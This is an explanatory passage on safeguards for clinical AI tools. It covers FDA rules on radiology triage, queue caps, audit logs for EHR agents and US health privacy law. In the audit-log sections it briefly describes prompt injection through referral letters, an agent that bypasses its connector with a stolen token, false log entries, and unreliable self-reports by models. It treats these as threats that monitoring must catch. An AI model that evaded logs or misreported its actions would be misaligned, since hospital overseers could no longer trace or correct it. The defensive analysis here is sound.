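A raise-only rule lets a tool move a case forward in the queue but never move it back or remove it. The US regulation on radiological triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, comes close to this rule. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes software that notifies chosen clinicians about urgent images. It states that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases".

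The regulation doesn't mention moving a case down the queue. Software that removed scans would clearly fall outside this type of device. Software that moved a scan behind its ordinary place would be hard to reconcile with the standard of care as the default, but this is an interpretation of the text, so a hospital can't assume that every cleared product only moves cases up.

FDA also lists a risk that positive notifications will delay the review of other patients' images. To address this, it requires manufacturers to test whether the device triages effectively and to describe its limitations in the labelling. FDA does not limit how many cases the software may prioritize, so a hospital that wants a limit has to set its own.

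The definition covers only radiological images, so tools that sort messages or score emergency patients fall outside it. In 2025, Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt some radiology software from premarket review, including triage products from companies that already had one cleared. Existing testing and labelling requirements would still have applied, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review).

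### What a false alarm costs

Suppose ten scans are waiting and a radiologist takes ten minutes to read each one. The first scan waits 0 minutes, the second 10 and the last 90, so the total wait is

0 + 10 + 20 + … + 90 = 450 minutes.

If a tool moves the last of ten scans to the front, that patient waits 90 minutes less and each of the other nine waits 10 minutes longer. Since 9 × 10 = 90, the total wait is still 450 minutes.

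Moving the patient ahead of nine others is well worth the delay if the patient is having a stroke. If it is a false alarm, the nine wait longer and nobody benefits. One of them may have an urgent condition that the tool doesn't look for.

A raise-only rule therefore spreads delays out rather than preventing them. If a tool wrongly moved the first scan to the back, that patient would wait an extra 90 minutes. The total wait would again stay the same, but an extra 90 minutes is much more dangerous for one patient with a bleed than an extra 10 minutes for each of nine patients. This is the main reason to treat lowering as a more powerful permission than raising.

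### A cap on raised cases

Ten-minute delays add up when the tool raises many cases. If it raised every scan, the order would not change at all and nobody would gain. To see what happens in between, let *n* be the number of scans in the queue, *t* the reading time, and *f* the share that the tool raises. If the raised scans are spread evenly through the queue and keep their order of arrival, then on average

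saving for a raised scan = (1 − *f*) × *n* × *t* ÷ 2

delay for any other scan = *f* × *n* × *t* ÷ 2

Now let *s* be the tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with the target condition whose scans it raises. These patients get the saving with probability *s* and the delay with probability 1 − *s*, so their average saving works out as

(*s* − *f*) × *n* × *t* ÷ 2

A more sensitive setting helps them only while *s* rises faster than *f*. The table shows this for a queue of 20 scans at ten minutes each, with invented figures for the tool.

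| Setting | Target cases found | Share of queue raised | Average saving for target patients | Average delay for scans not raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 75 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Middle | 95% | 15% | 80 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Loose | 99% | 40% | 59 minutes | 40 minutes |

The loose setting finds the most strokes, but it is worse than the middle setting for stroke patients and for everyone whose scan it doesn't move up the queue. Even moving from the strict setting to the middle one is debatable, because it shortens the wait for stroke patients by five minutes on average but adds ten minutes to the wait for each of the others.

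Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation, in which new scans kept arriving for one fairly busy radiologist. The tool looked for a blocked artery in the brain, and other patients had a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. The tool saved patients with a blocked artery the most time when it wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without one. At that rate, it delayed patients with a bleed by less than about 15 minutes. With more false alarms, it saved patients with a blocked artery less time and delayed those with a bleed by up to about 50 minutes.

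The tool in the simulation examined only CT angiograms, which made up 30% of all scans, and 12.5% of those showed a blocked artery. At the peak, it was therefore moving roughly 9% of all scans up the queue. A hospital with a similar mix could set its cap at or below that level, but it should run the calculation with its own figures. Mastrianni and colleagues have published their software for doing this, but nobody has yet checked its predictions for several tools against a real clinic.

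The cap should apply to all tools on a worklist combined, because four tools that each stayed within a 9% cap could together raise more than a third of the queue. When the simulation included a second tool, for subdural bleeds, patients with either target condition waited less. Patients with bleeding around the brain, which neither tool looked for, were significantly delayed, even though the researchers had ranked it as more urgent than a subdural bleed.

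A cap can also stop the tools from moving up a truly urgent scan, for example after a bus crash. When the tools reach the cap, the software should stop reordering scans automatically and send each further alert to the radiologist on duty, who can move the scan by hand.

### Trials of AI triage

Faster reports don't necessarily lead to faster treatment. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts in England. The hospitals switched AI prioritisation on or off at random each day. Staff could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of moving suspicious X-rays forward.

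| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

The reports came almost 13 hours sooner, but the two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues think the reports were still not fast enough to change what happened next, perhaps because hospitals lacked the capacity to arrange further tests straight away. In their earlier, smaller study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. They now advise against using AI to reorder these X-rays.

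The trial also shows how often such a tool can be wrong. Expert review found that the AI had falsely flagged an opacity (an unusually white area) on 11,284 X-rays, or 12% of the total. It also classed the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer as normal, so it would have given about one in ten of them no priority.

Results for more urgent scans are mixed. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) notes that studies of scans for blood clots in the lungs have had conflicting results on whether triage software saves time. One, by Batra and colleagues, found that the software saved 12 minutes for scans that showed a clot.

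*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage or one of two standard scales. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester Triage System, and the complication rate was 4.42% instead of 10.25%. These differences are surprisingly large for a change in how staff assign priority. A hospital should wait for other departments to repeat the result before using it to justify giving a tool more power.

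### When the score is wrong or missing

Even a correct raise-only rule can leave a patient waiting indefinitely. If a newly raised scan arrives every ten minutes and each takes ten minutes to read, the radiologist never gets to the ordinary ones. The worklist software therefore needs a maximum wait that applies whatever the score. For example, a scan that has waited an hour could go next, behind only the cases that a clinician has marked as emergencies. The hospital's clinicians would have to set the limit for each queue. If many cases reach it at once, the software should alert a manager, because the department has more work than its staff can handle and reordering the queue won't fix that.

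The tool will also fail sometimes, and the FDA lists missing, late and incorrect results among the risks. Each case should enter the ordinary queue as soon as it arrives, before the tool has scored it, so that it keeps its place if the tool crashes. If the system held scans back until they had a score, a crash would stop the whole queue.

Missing scores can cause a less noticeable failure. If the worklist sorts by score and treats a blank as zero, every scan in a format the tool can't read goes to the bottom. Staff can test for this by sending an unreadable file and checking where it appears in the list. The screen should also distinguish "not assessed" from "nothing found", since a radiologist who is used to red flags may be reassured when there isn't one.

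A person should review every downgrade before it takes effect, including when the tool withdraws its own earlier alert. Until then, the case keeps its place in the queue. The audit log should record the old and new priority levels and who approved the change. The reviewer has to open the original message or scan, because a label such as "medication question, routine" would give a nurse no reason to suspect low potassium.

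Human review takes time, which partly cancels the benefit of letting a tool clear trivial messages out of the way, and reviewers also approve mistakes, as they do with orders. But if the tool only moves urgent messages up, the trivial ones fall behind without anyone having to downgrade them, and the maximum wait still ensures that somebody reads them.

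## Audit logs: recording what the tool did and for whom

Suppose the patient on the new diuretic returns to hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm and a potassium level of 2.4. The follow-up blood test could have caught the low potassium, but the EHR shows it scheduled for five weeks after discharge instead of one. The hospital needs to know whether the discharge assistant proposed that date or the doctor chose it, and whether other patients are affected. Staff will check the audit log, which records who or what accessed or changed data, when and with what result. If the log names only the doctor, they won't be able to answer most of their questions.

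| Question | If the log names only the doctor | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool and version acted? | No answer | The application, and the versions of its model and instructions |
| For whom? | The doctor, who may have done the work by hand | The doctor and the application, separately |
| On which patient? | The patient | The patient |
| After reading what? | The tool's reads, mixed with the doctor's own | Reads grouped by each run of the tool |
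| With what permission? | The doctor's role, at most | The access token, which leads to its scopes |
| Who approved the result? | The doctor, as both author and approver | One entry for the draft and another for the signature |

If someone's account opens forty documents in three seconds, software probably did it, but the log should record this so that investigators don't have to guess. Otherwise, a doctor could face questions about an HIV result that only the tool had read. A missing version number can create the most work. If an update on Monday caused a wrong date in an order, staff could use logged version numbers to list every order the new version prepared, instead of checking all orders.

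### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR has two resources for this purpose. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines a log entry for an event such as a read, a login, a change of settings or a decision to refuse access. A Provenance resource describes how an item in the record came to be in its current state. Reading an allergy produces only an AuditEvent, but when the assistant creates the potassium test, there should be both.

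The application that starts a change usually prepares the Provenance record, while the server that responds often creates an AuditEvent. If a bug in the connector credits an order to the wrong source, the server's entry provides a separate account. The two records can also refer to each other. In HL7's *Example Provenance/example5 (XML)*, the Provenance points to an AuditEvent, which points to the patient's consent.

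HL7 built AuditEvent on older standards and credits ASTM E2147 with establishing the idea of security audit logs for healthcare, including an account of who has received a patient's data. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), which writes detailed instructions for combining health standards, defined audit records alongside secure transport and access controls in its ATNA profile. ISO 27789 sets out the events an EHR needs to log, and NIST SP 800-92 covers how to manage logs and report from them.

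### How the standards represent software acting for a person

IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2025) includes a pattern for requests that carry an access token. Each entry must identify the application by its client ID. If the entry also names a user, it must mark that person as the requester and include the token's ID. The user is optional, which makes sense because a service account may have nobody signed in. *CH EPR FHIR (R4)* (2024), a specification for Switzerland's electronic patient record, also lists the application, the server and the main user separately.

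This works well for the discharge assistant, but a client ID normally stays the same when a vendor changes the model, so the connector has to record the model version itself.

The standards are weaker when one agent calls another. If the discharge assistant calls the pharmacy agent to check for interactions, an AuditEvent can list the doctor and both agents, but the list doesn't show who was acting for whom. HL7 acknowledged this problem in a change request. Version 5.2.0 of HL7's *FHIR Core Extensions Registry* includes a draft, experimental "on behalf of" field for AuditEvent, and Provenance has a similar field built in. Both fields can name a person or an organisation as the delegator, but not another piece of software, so neither can record that the pharmacy agent acted for the discharge assistant.

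The authorization system may already have lost this information. Tallam argues that existing systems usually keep only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. Until the standards improve, the connector can log each hand-off as a separate event, with identifiers for both agents' work.

### Marking data that AI produced

HL7 has also drafted guidance on marking AI-produced data, called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. Its November 2026 build requires every resource that AI has influenced to carry the label `AIAST` ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). Developers can also label a single element, such as one diagnosis code in a longer report. The build is named as a first trial-use release but is marked as not an authorized publication, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its EHR supports the label.

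The rule has changed during drafting. In a July 2026 build, HL7 strongly recommended using both the label and Provenance, but did not require the label because it might have adverse effects in some uses. The newer build makes the label mandatory and leaves Provenance optional, so a missing Provenance record doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether anyone checked it. A potassium order that a doctor reviewed carefully and a summary nobody read would have the same label. Provenance can supply this information by naming the AI system as author and the doctor as verifier, and by pointing to the prompt and the records that the model received. Recording all of this creates a lot of data, and the July build suggested that doing so might not be justified after a tool's initial use.

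HL7 also leaves it to the system that produces the data to flag AI involvement. If a doctor copies a paragraph from an emailed draft, as physicians could in the Stanford trial, the EHR will probably attribute the text to the doctor.

### One blood test, from launch to signature

Here is a simplified AuditEvent for the assistant's potassium test, with invented values and the field names from FHIR release 5.

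| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | `C` | The request created something |
| `recorded` | `2026-11-24T09:13:31Z` | The time of the entry, in UTC |
| `outcome` | Success | The server accepted the request |
| `patient` | `Patient/4471` | The patient |
| `agent` (first) | `Device/discharge-assistant-3.2` | The application and its version |
| `agent` (second) | `Practitioner/217`, with `requestor` set to true | The doctor who started the assistant |
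| `policy` (under the second agent) | Token `58c1` | The permission for the request |
| `source` | The hospital's FHIR server | The system that reported the event |
| `entity` | `ServiceRequest/9920`, version 1 | The unsigned order |
| `detail` (under the entity) | Run `7f3a` | The run of the assistant that led to the order |

Many of these fields differ in release 4, which IHE's patterns rely on. For example, HL7 added the separate `patient` field only in release 5, so anyone searching servers on both releases has to look for the patient in two places.

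The entry does not show what the assistant had read or what happened to the order afterwards. Staff need the other entries from the same run to find that out.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded by | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12:40 | Authorization server | Issues a token for this doctor, patient and application | Token `58c1` |
| 09:12:41 | Connector | Starts the run and notes the versions of the model and instructions | Token `58c1`, run `7f3a` |
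| 09:12:42 to 09:12:58 | FHIR server | Returns 31 reads and searches, with an entry for each | Token `58c1`, run `7f3a` |
| 09:13:30 | Connector | Accepts the model's tool call for a potassium test on 1 December | Run `7f3a` |
| 09:13:31 | FHIR server | Creates the unsigned order | Token `58c1`, run `7f3a`, order `9920` |
| 09:13:36 | Connector | Refuses the model's request for another patient's results | Run `7f3a` |
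| 09:21:10 | EHR | Saves the doctor's change of date to 29 December, and the signature | Order `9920`, version 2 |

The assistant proposed the right date, and the doctor changed it, perhaps by clicking the wrong row of a calendar. A log that listed only the doctor could not have shown that the assistant had proposed a different date.

The token's ID can't link all these events, because a long run may need a second token and the doctor signs the order in the EHR without using the assistant's token. The connector should therefore create a run number, send it with every request and save it as one of the order's identifiers. Anyone who starts from the signature can then find the run through the order. The hospital should check that its FHIR server logs the run number.

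Log entries for reads should include the version of each item the assistant read. Laboratories sometimes correct results, and a pointer to the current version could make it look as if the assistant had ignored a value that didn't exist at the time.

### Refused attempts and missing entries

A refused request changes nothing in the record, but it shows where the tool attempted something outside its limits. HL7 lists access control decisions among the events to log. Each layer has to log its own refusals, because a request that the connector blocks never reaches the EHR. A hospital that collects only the EHR's log would not know that the model had requested another patient's results at 09:13:36.

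A single blocked request may be a simple mistake, but fifty in an hour, all in charts that contain the same referral letter, suggest a prompt injection. Blocked requests can also show that a rule is too strict. If the connector keeps blocking requests for the charts of newborn patients' mothers, the hospital may need an exception for linked charts.

HL7 expects several systems to record the same event, and treats missing or conflicting entries as a sign of a security problem. For example, the connector might log 31 reads under token `58c1` while the FHIR server logs 400. A reviewer would have to compare the two logs to see that the other 369 reads must have come from somewhere else, such as an agent that had obtained the token and bypassed the connector.

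### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone who misuses a tool may also try to remove the evidence. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and even a small change to the text gives a different value. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so every value depends on all the entries before it:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

In a simplified example, the entries are the numbers 12, 45 and 83, and each entry's hash is the last two digits of (7 × previous hash + entry), starting from a previous hash of zero.

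- First entry: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the hash is 12.
- Second entry: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so the hash is 29.
- Third entry: 7 × 29 + 83 = 286, so the hash is 86.

If someone changes the second entry from 45 to 46, its hash becomes 30 and the last hash becomes 93. Anyone who saved the original last hash, 86, can see that the log has changed. This toy function is easy to defeat, because changing the third entry to 76 brings the last hash back to 86. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a change that restores the original hash.

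An attacker who controls an entire hash-chained log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. So the hospital has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system that the log's administrators can't change. Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish these hashes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, and it took about 48 millionths of a second per event. A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

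The log also needs separate storage. The connector should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the model should have no access. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the software around the model write the records, because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. A write scope with an asterisk may include AuditEvent and let a tool add false entries to the log.

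All the systems' clocks must be synchronized. If the connector's clock is two minutes slow, its log will show the potassium order before the reads that led to it, and staff may wrongly conclude that the assistant never looked at the chart. IHE notes that security audits usually need a consistent time base such as UTC. Using UTC also avoids confusion on the autumn night when clocks go back and 1:30 happens twice. A shared time server can keep the clocks synchronized, as NHS North West Genomics suggests in its guidance on audit entries.

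### What tool-call logs miss

Many agent products log each tool call's function, inputs and result. This is enough for a short task. During a longer task, the software around the model also shortens the conversation, saves memories, repeats failed steps and passes work to other agents. A mistake in any of these steps can cause a bad tool call later.

Suppose the doctor tells the assistant that nobody should take blood from the patient's left arm. The chart is long, so the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary that omits this instruction. The order for the potassium test then lacks the warning, but the tool-call log shows a valid order and no error. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints first and storing them separately preserved most of them. The log should list the constraints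 before and after each summary, so that software can compare the two lists.

An agent's saved memories can lose their source. A patient might write, "I think my doctor said I don't need more blood tests." If the agent saves this as "no more blood tests needed", a later run may treat it as a medical decision. In one cited study, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system made this kind of mistake. A record of where each memory came from would let staff trace a missed test back to the patient's message.

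A tool that retries an action can use the same approval twice, so the log needs an identifier for each approval and a count of its uses. When one agent hands work to another, the log also needs the task, permissions and data passed between them. Otherwise staff might see that a pharmacy agent stopped an anticoagulant but not that the suggestion came from an old letter a discharge assistant had read.

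Undoing a step can also be incomplete, because the model company's server may keep part of the abandoned attempt in its working memory. In one study, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually can't inspect that memory, but it can start a fresh session after an abandoned attempt and log that it did so.

Shah and Kathrotia also used their 120 runs with planted faults, along with 120 harmless ones, to compare different kinds of log.

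| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard traces of an agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full records of each step | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between the information entering and leaving each step, otherwise full records identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases. Removing the approvals and the details of undone steps instead caused a smaller drop, to 65.0%. A hospital that can't record everything should therefore probably record the links first.

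The results for the full records are probably too high, as are the earlier figures from these tests. The tool-call log's failure is easier to believe, because the log didn't contain the information that most of these faults affected.

### Using the log

A log is useful only if someone looks at it. The agency that ran Australia's Medicare portal learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email. Software can check for some patterns continuously, and tools are easier to monitor than people because tools' work varies less. If the discharge assistant normally makes 20 to 60 reads in a run, an alert at 200 would rarely interrupt legitimate work.

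Another useful alert flags use of the tool on a patient the user isn't treating. The assistant's token covers one patient, but a doctor could still launch it on a neighbour's chart. For a service account, which may have access to thousands of charts, the software can compare each patient with the list for the job, such as today's expected discharges. These alerts depend on accurate lists. If the care team list isn't updated, a doctor covering a colleague's ward at short notice will trigger them repeatedly.

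If a hospital's tools take 20,000 actions a day and 0.5% of them trigger an alert, staff have 100 alerts to check each day. Better records can reduce false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which general monitoring rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs didn't record approvals or times. A rule against unapproved orders can't work well if the log doesn't show which orders someone approved.

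Alerts find only the patterns that somebody anticipated, so staff should also review a random sample of runs. If 1% of runs contain a certain problem, a sample of 100 has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 raises this to about 95%. Reviewers can add all the runs with refused requests or restricted records, where problems are more likely. They can also compare each draft order with the version that the doctor signed. If doctors start to change the potassium date in half of all cases, the tool has probably got worse. If they sign forty orders in a minute, they are probably not reading them.

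The hospital also has to decide what happens when logging fails. Tallam recommends that an action go ahead only if every relevant control has confirmed it. For the potassium test, the connector would log the attempt, create the order, and then log whether the order was created. If it couldn't log the attempt, it wouldn't create the order. If staff saw an attempt with no logged outcome, they would know that something had crashed halfway and that they should check whether the order exists.

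Blocking the assistant in this way causes little harm, because the doctor can still read the chart and order the test in the EHR. But it lets an attacker stop the tool by flooding the log, a problem Shah and Kathrotia leave open. A hospital could let a read-only tool continue for a few minutes and hold its log entries in a local queue, but stopping is safer for a tool that creates orders.

### Patient data, storage and the limits of a log

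A full log of the assistant's input would copy much of the chart into a second database, perhaps including a psychiatric note that few people are allowed to open in the EHR. HL7 warns that prompts can contain patient data and need protection. The connector can usually record the identifier and version of each item instead of its text. Staff who need the text can open the item in the EHR, where the usual access rules apply. Some text, such as the doctor's request and the model's draft, exists nowhere else, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping it in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

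Replacing patient numbers with ordinary hashes doesn't protect them much. An NHS number has ten digits, and a computer can hash every possible number in minutes and look for matches. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret key, prevents this as long as the key is safe. Even short log entries can be sensitive, since an entry showing that the assistant opened notes from an HIV clinic reveals that the patient went there. The hospital should therefore delete logs once it no longer needs them, within legal retention periods.

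Text logs take little storage. At 512 bytes per event, a run with 1,000 events takes about half a megabyte, so 200 discharges a day would produce about 100 megabytes. An agent that clicks through the EHR's screens needs far more storage because its log has to include screenshots. At 500 megabytes a run, which is within Shah and Kathrotia's estimate, the same discharges would take 100 gigabytes a day.

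An audit log can help a hospital detect harm, but it doesn't block the action that causes it. Hospital staff know that someone may review their access and that they could lose their jobs, which deters many of them from looking up a neighbour's record. There is little reason to expect logging to deter a model in the same way. An alert based on the log also can't retrieve a test result that has already left the hospital.

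Even a complete log may not explain a mistake. It can show that the assistant read a potassium result of 3.2 and then proposed a test in five weeks, but not why the model chose that date. Staff could ask the model, but its explanation might be wrong. They would learn more by running the same model version on the same input several times, then changing one item at a time. They can do this only if the log preserved the version and the input.

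## What the law requires of access limits and logs

If a hospital's log names only the doctor, the hospital can't find out whether the AI assistant chose the late date for the potassium test, but it may well have complied with the law. Rules in the United States, the European Union and England all require hospitals or their suppliers to control risks from access to patient records. Most of these rules regulate people who sign in to a system, so applying them to software that acts for those people takes some interpretation.

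| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Is a written policy enough? | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle their patient data | Access limits, a unique identity for each user, and activity logs | No, systems have to enforce the access limits | In force, with a stricter version delayed |
| HIPAA minimum-necessary rule (US) | The same organisations | Reasonable efforts to use only the data a task needs | No, the hospital must also try to limit access | In force |
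| EHR certification (US) | Developers who want certification | Access control, protected logs and a FHIR interface | No, the product must have the functions | In force, with some parts ending from 28 December |
| Medical device law (US) | Developers whose software counts as a device | Evidence and controls that depend on the risk | No | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs and human oversight | No, the system must support both | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
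| European Health Data Space (EU) | Manufacturers of EHR systems | A component that logs access | No | EHR duties start in stages from March 2029 |
| GDPR (EU) | The hospital, as the organisation in control of the data | By default, only the data each purpose needs | No, it requires technical and organisational measures | In force |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Manufacturers and health organisations, respectively | A managed list of hazards and a safety case | Not by itself, since the controls have to work | In force |

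### HIPAA's Security Rule

The Security Rule is part of HIPAA, a set of American rules named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule's official text, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires technical policies and procedures that allow access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights. So a hospital has to decide what the discharge assistant may open, and its systems have to enforce that decision. Telling the model to stay within one chart would be a weak way to comply, because the EHR would still supply any other chart the model requested.

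A companion section, 45 CFR 164.308, requires a risk analysis and policies for authorising access, but leaves the hospital a lot of freedom. According to the official commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, the health department (HHS) had proposed requiring access based on context, role or user. The final rule instead required unique user identification and a procedure for emergencies. A broad service account is therefore not automatically illegal, but a hospital would have to justify it in its risk analysis.

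The rule requires a unique name or number for each user. HIPAA defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, and its definition of a person covers humans and organisations but not programs. The assistant therefore probably does not need a unique identity, though the doctor does. Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) describes the identifier as a way to link users with actions taken "by or on behalf of" them. On that reading, a hospital could log all 31 of the assistant's reads under the doctor's name.

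Giving the vendor the doctor's password would be harder to justify, because the hospital must verify that any person or entity seeking access, including the vendor, is the one it claims to be.

Hospitals must also have ways to "record and examine" activity in their systems, and section 164.308 requires them to review logs and access reports regularly. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle with HHS after someone used a former employee's login daily for a year to reach the data of 80,000 people. Memorial had a policy on reviewing access but hadn't followed it for these users, even though it had identified the risk.

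HIPAA doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. It requires organisations to keep their security policies and related documentation for six years, but it isn't clear whether this covers every raw log entry.

Some of the detailed requirements are "required" and others are "addressable". *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards*, from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, warns practitioners that addressable doesn't mean optional. An organisation must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate for it, and adopt the measure if it is. Otherwise, it must document why not and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable.

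The law requires unique user identification and emergency access, while automatic logoff and encryption are addressable. Automatic logoff ends a session after a period of inactivity, so it is a poor safeguard against an agent that stays active. A time limit on the whole session, such as an expiring access token, would work better.

HHS proposed a much stricter rule in January 2025. It would end the distinction between required and addressable measures, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. It would also require a unique identifier for each "technology asset", a term that includes software. This would come close to requiring a separate identity for the discharge assistant.

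The proposal has no legal force. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS now lists it as a long-term action and has moved its projected final decision from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections, and Clark Hill thinks HHS may be considering a narrower version.

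### How much of the chart may a tool read?

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, 45 CFR 164.502(b), requires reasonable efforts to limit patient data to what is needed for the purpose. Its exception for treatment covers disclosures to a healthcare provider and requests by one, but doesn't mention uses. HIPAA defines uses as the sharing, examination or analysis of data within the organisation that holds it.

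When the discharge assistant reads a chart on the hospital's own servers, the hospital is using the data, so the rule applies even though the purpose is treatment. Section 164.514(d) requires the hospital to identify which members of its workforce need access, to which categories of data and under what conditions, and to make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. The section refers to people in the workforce, so the natural way to cover a tool is to treat its access as part of that of the staff who use it.

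This doesn't force the hospital to hide most of the chart from the assistant. HHS accepts policies that let clinicians see a patient's whole record if the hospital explains why they need it. A hospital could make the same case for the assistant, since an old note may contain the only mention of lithium. But the assistant's task is narrower than the doctor's, and the hospital would struggle to explain why drafting a summary requires the patient's insurance number.

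If the model runs on a vendor's servers, however, the hospital is disclosing data to another organisation. A software company isn't usually a healthcare provider, so the treatment exception probably doesn't apply. The hospital needs a contract that binds the vendor to HIPAA's terms (a business associate agreement), and the vendor must also follow the minimum-necessary rule.

### Certified EHRs after HTI-5

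The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for EHR software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified product, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

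Certification covers what a product can do. The hospital still chooses the settings, so a certified EHR can have a service account that can read every chart.

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but after objections it removed 14, revised seven and left 39 alone. These are the changes that matter most for AI tools:

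| Criterion in 45 CFR 170.315 | What it covers | After HTI-5 |
|---|---|---|
| (d)(1) | Authentication, access control and authorization | Stays |
| (d)(2), (d)(3) and (d)(10) | Audit logs, protection against tampering, and audit reports | Stay |
| (g)(10) | The FHIR interface through which applications reach patient data | Stays |
| (b)(7) and (b)(8) | Security tags on summaries sent between organisations | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
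| (b)(11) | Decision support | Loses its requirements on AI transparency and risk management |
| (g)(3) | Safety-enhanced design | Developers attest to it and no longer have to report test results |

ONC's most important decision for access limits was to keep the security criteria, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC will reconsider its approach to them in a later rule. According to Alabama HIMSS, a regional health IT association, certified decision-support software must also meet the criteria on access control and auditing from January 2028. HTI-5 appears to keep that deadline.

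The loss of the security-tag criteria could affect what a tool reads. If a hospital uses sensitivity labels to keep psychotherapy notes from the discharge assistant, it depends on other hospitals to label the records they send. ONC points out that developers can keep a function after its criterion ends. But hospitals should test whether imported documents keep their tags, since certifiers won't check this.

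The decision-support criterion had required developers to give users information about how a predictive tool was built and evaluated. Officials argued that few clinicians had looked at this information. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the criterion, according to HealthDay (2026), because such information helps hospitals trust AI tools and keep patients safe. Both positions can be right, because the committee that decides whether to buy a tool may need a description of its training data even if a doctor on a ward round has little use for one. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts.

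A certified FHIR interface must also be able to revoke an application's access within an hour of a request, according to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024). The underlying rule concerns patients who withdraw permission from an app, so a hospital should check that it can revoke the discharge assistant's access just as quickly.

The certified FHIR interface lets applications read data but doesn't have to accept notes or orders from them. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text of HTI-5, says that future requirements should "move beyond read-only interactions". The agency also hopes developers will combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol. If certification comes to cover write access without requiring narrow write permissions, many more tools could gain the ability to create orders before hospitals have a standard way to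 restrict it.

### When refusing a tool may be illegal

American law also limits how far a hospital or vendor can restrict access. It prohibits information blocking, which is a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it. A healthcare provider breaks the rule only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere. EHR developers face a stricter test and can break the rule even if they didn't know the practice was likely to interfere, as long as they should have known.

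A hospital may be able to refuse a company that wants its AI tool to change patients' records, because one exception to the information-blocking rules allows refusals of some third-party requests to modify data. McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* describes ONC's proposal to abolish this exception, but the final rule kept it. An EHR vendor can't use the exception against a hospital for which it handles patient data, so it would need another reason to refuse a tool the hospital had chosen.

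A separate exception covers security measures. The measure must address a specific risk, and the organisation must apply it consistently and without discrimination. A hospital could more easily defend refusing `patient/*.cruds` to a tool that only summarises charts than refusing every AI product as a matter of principle.

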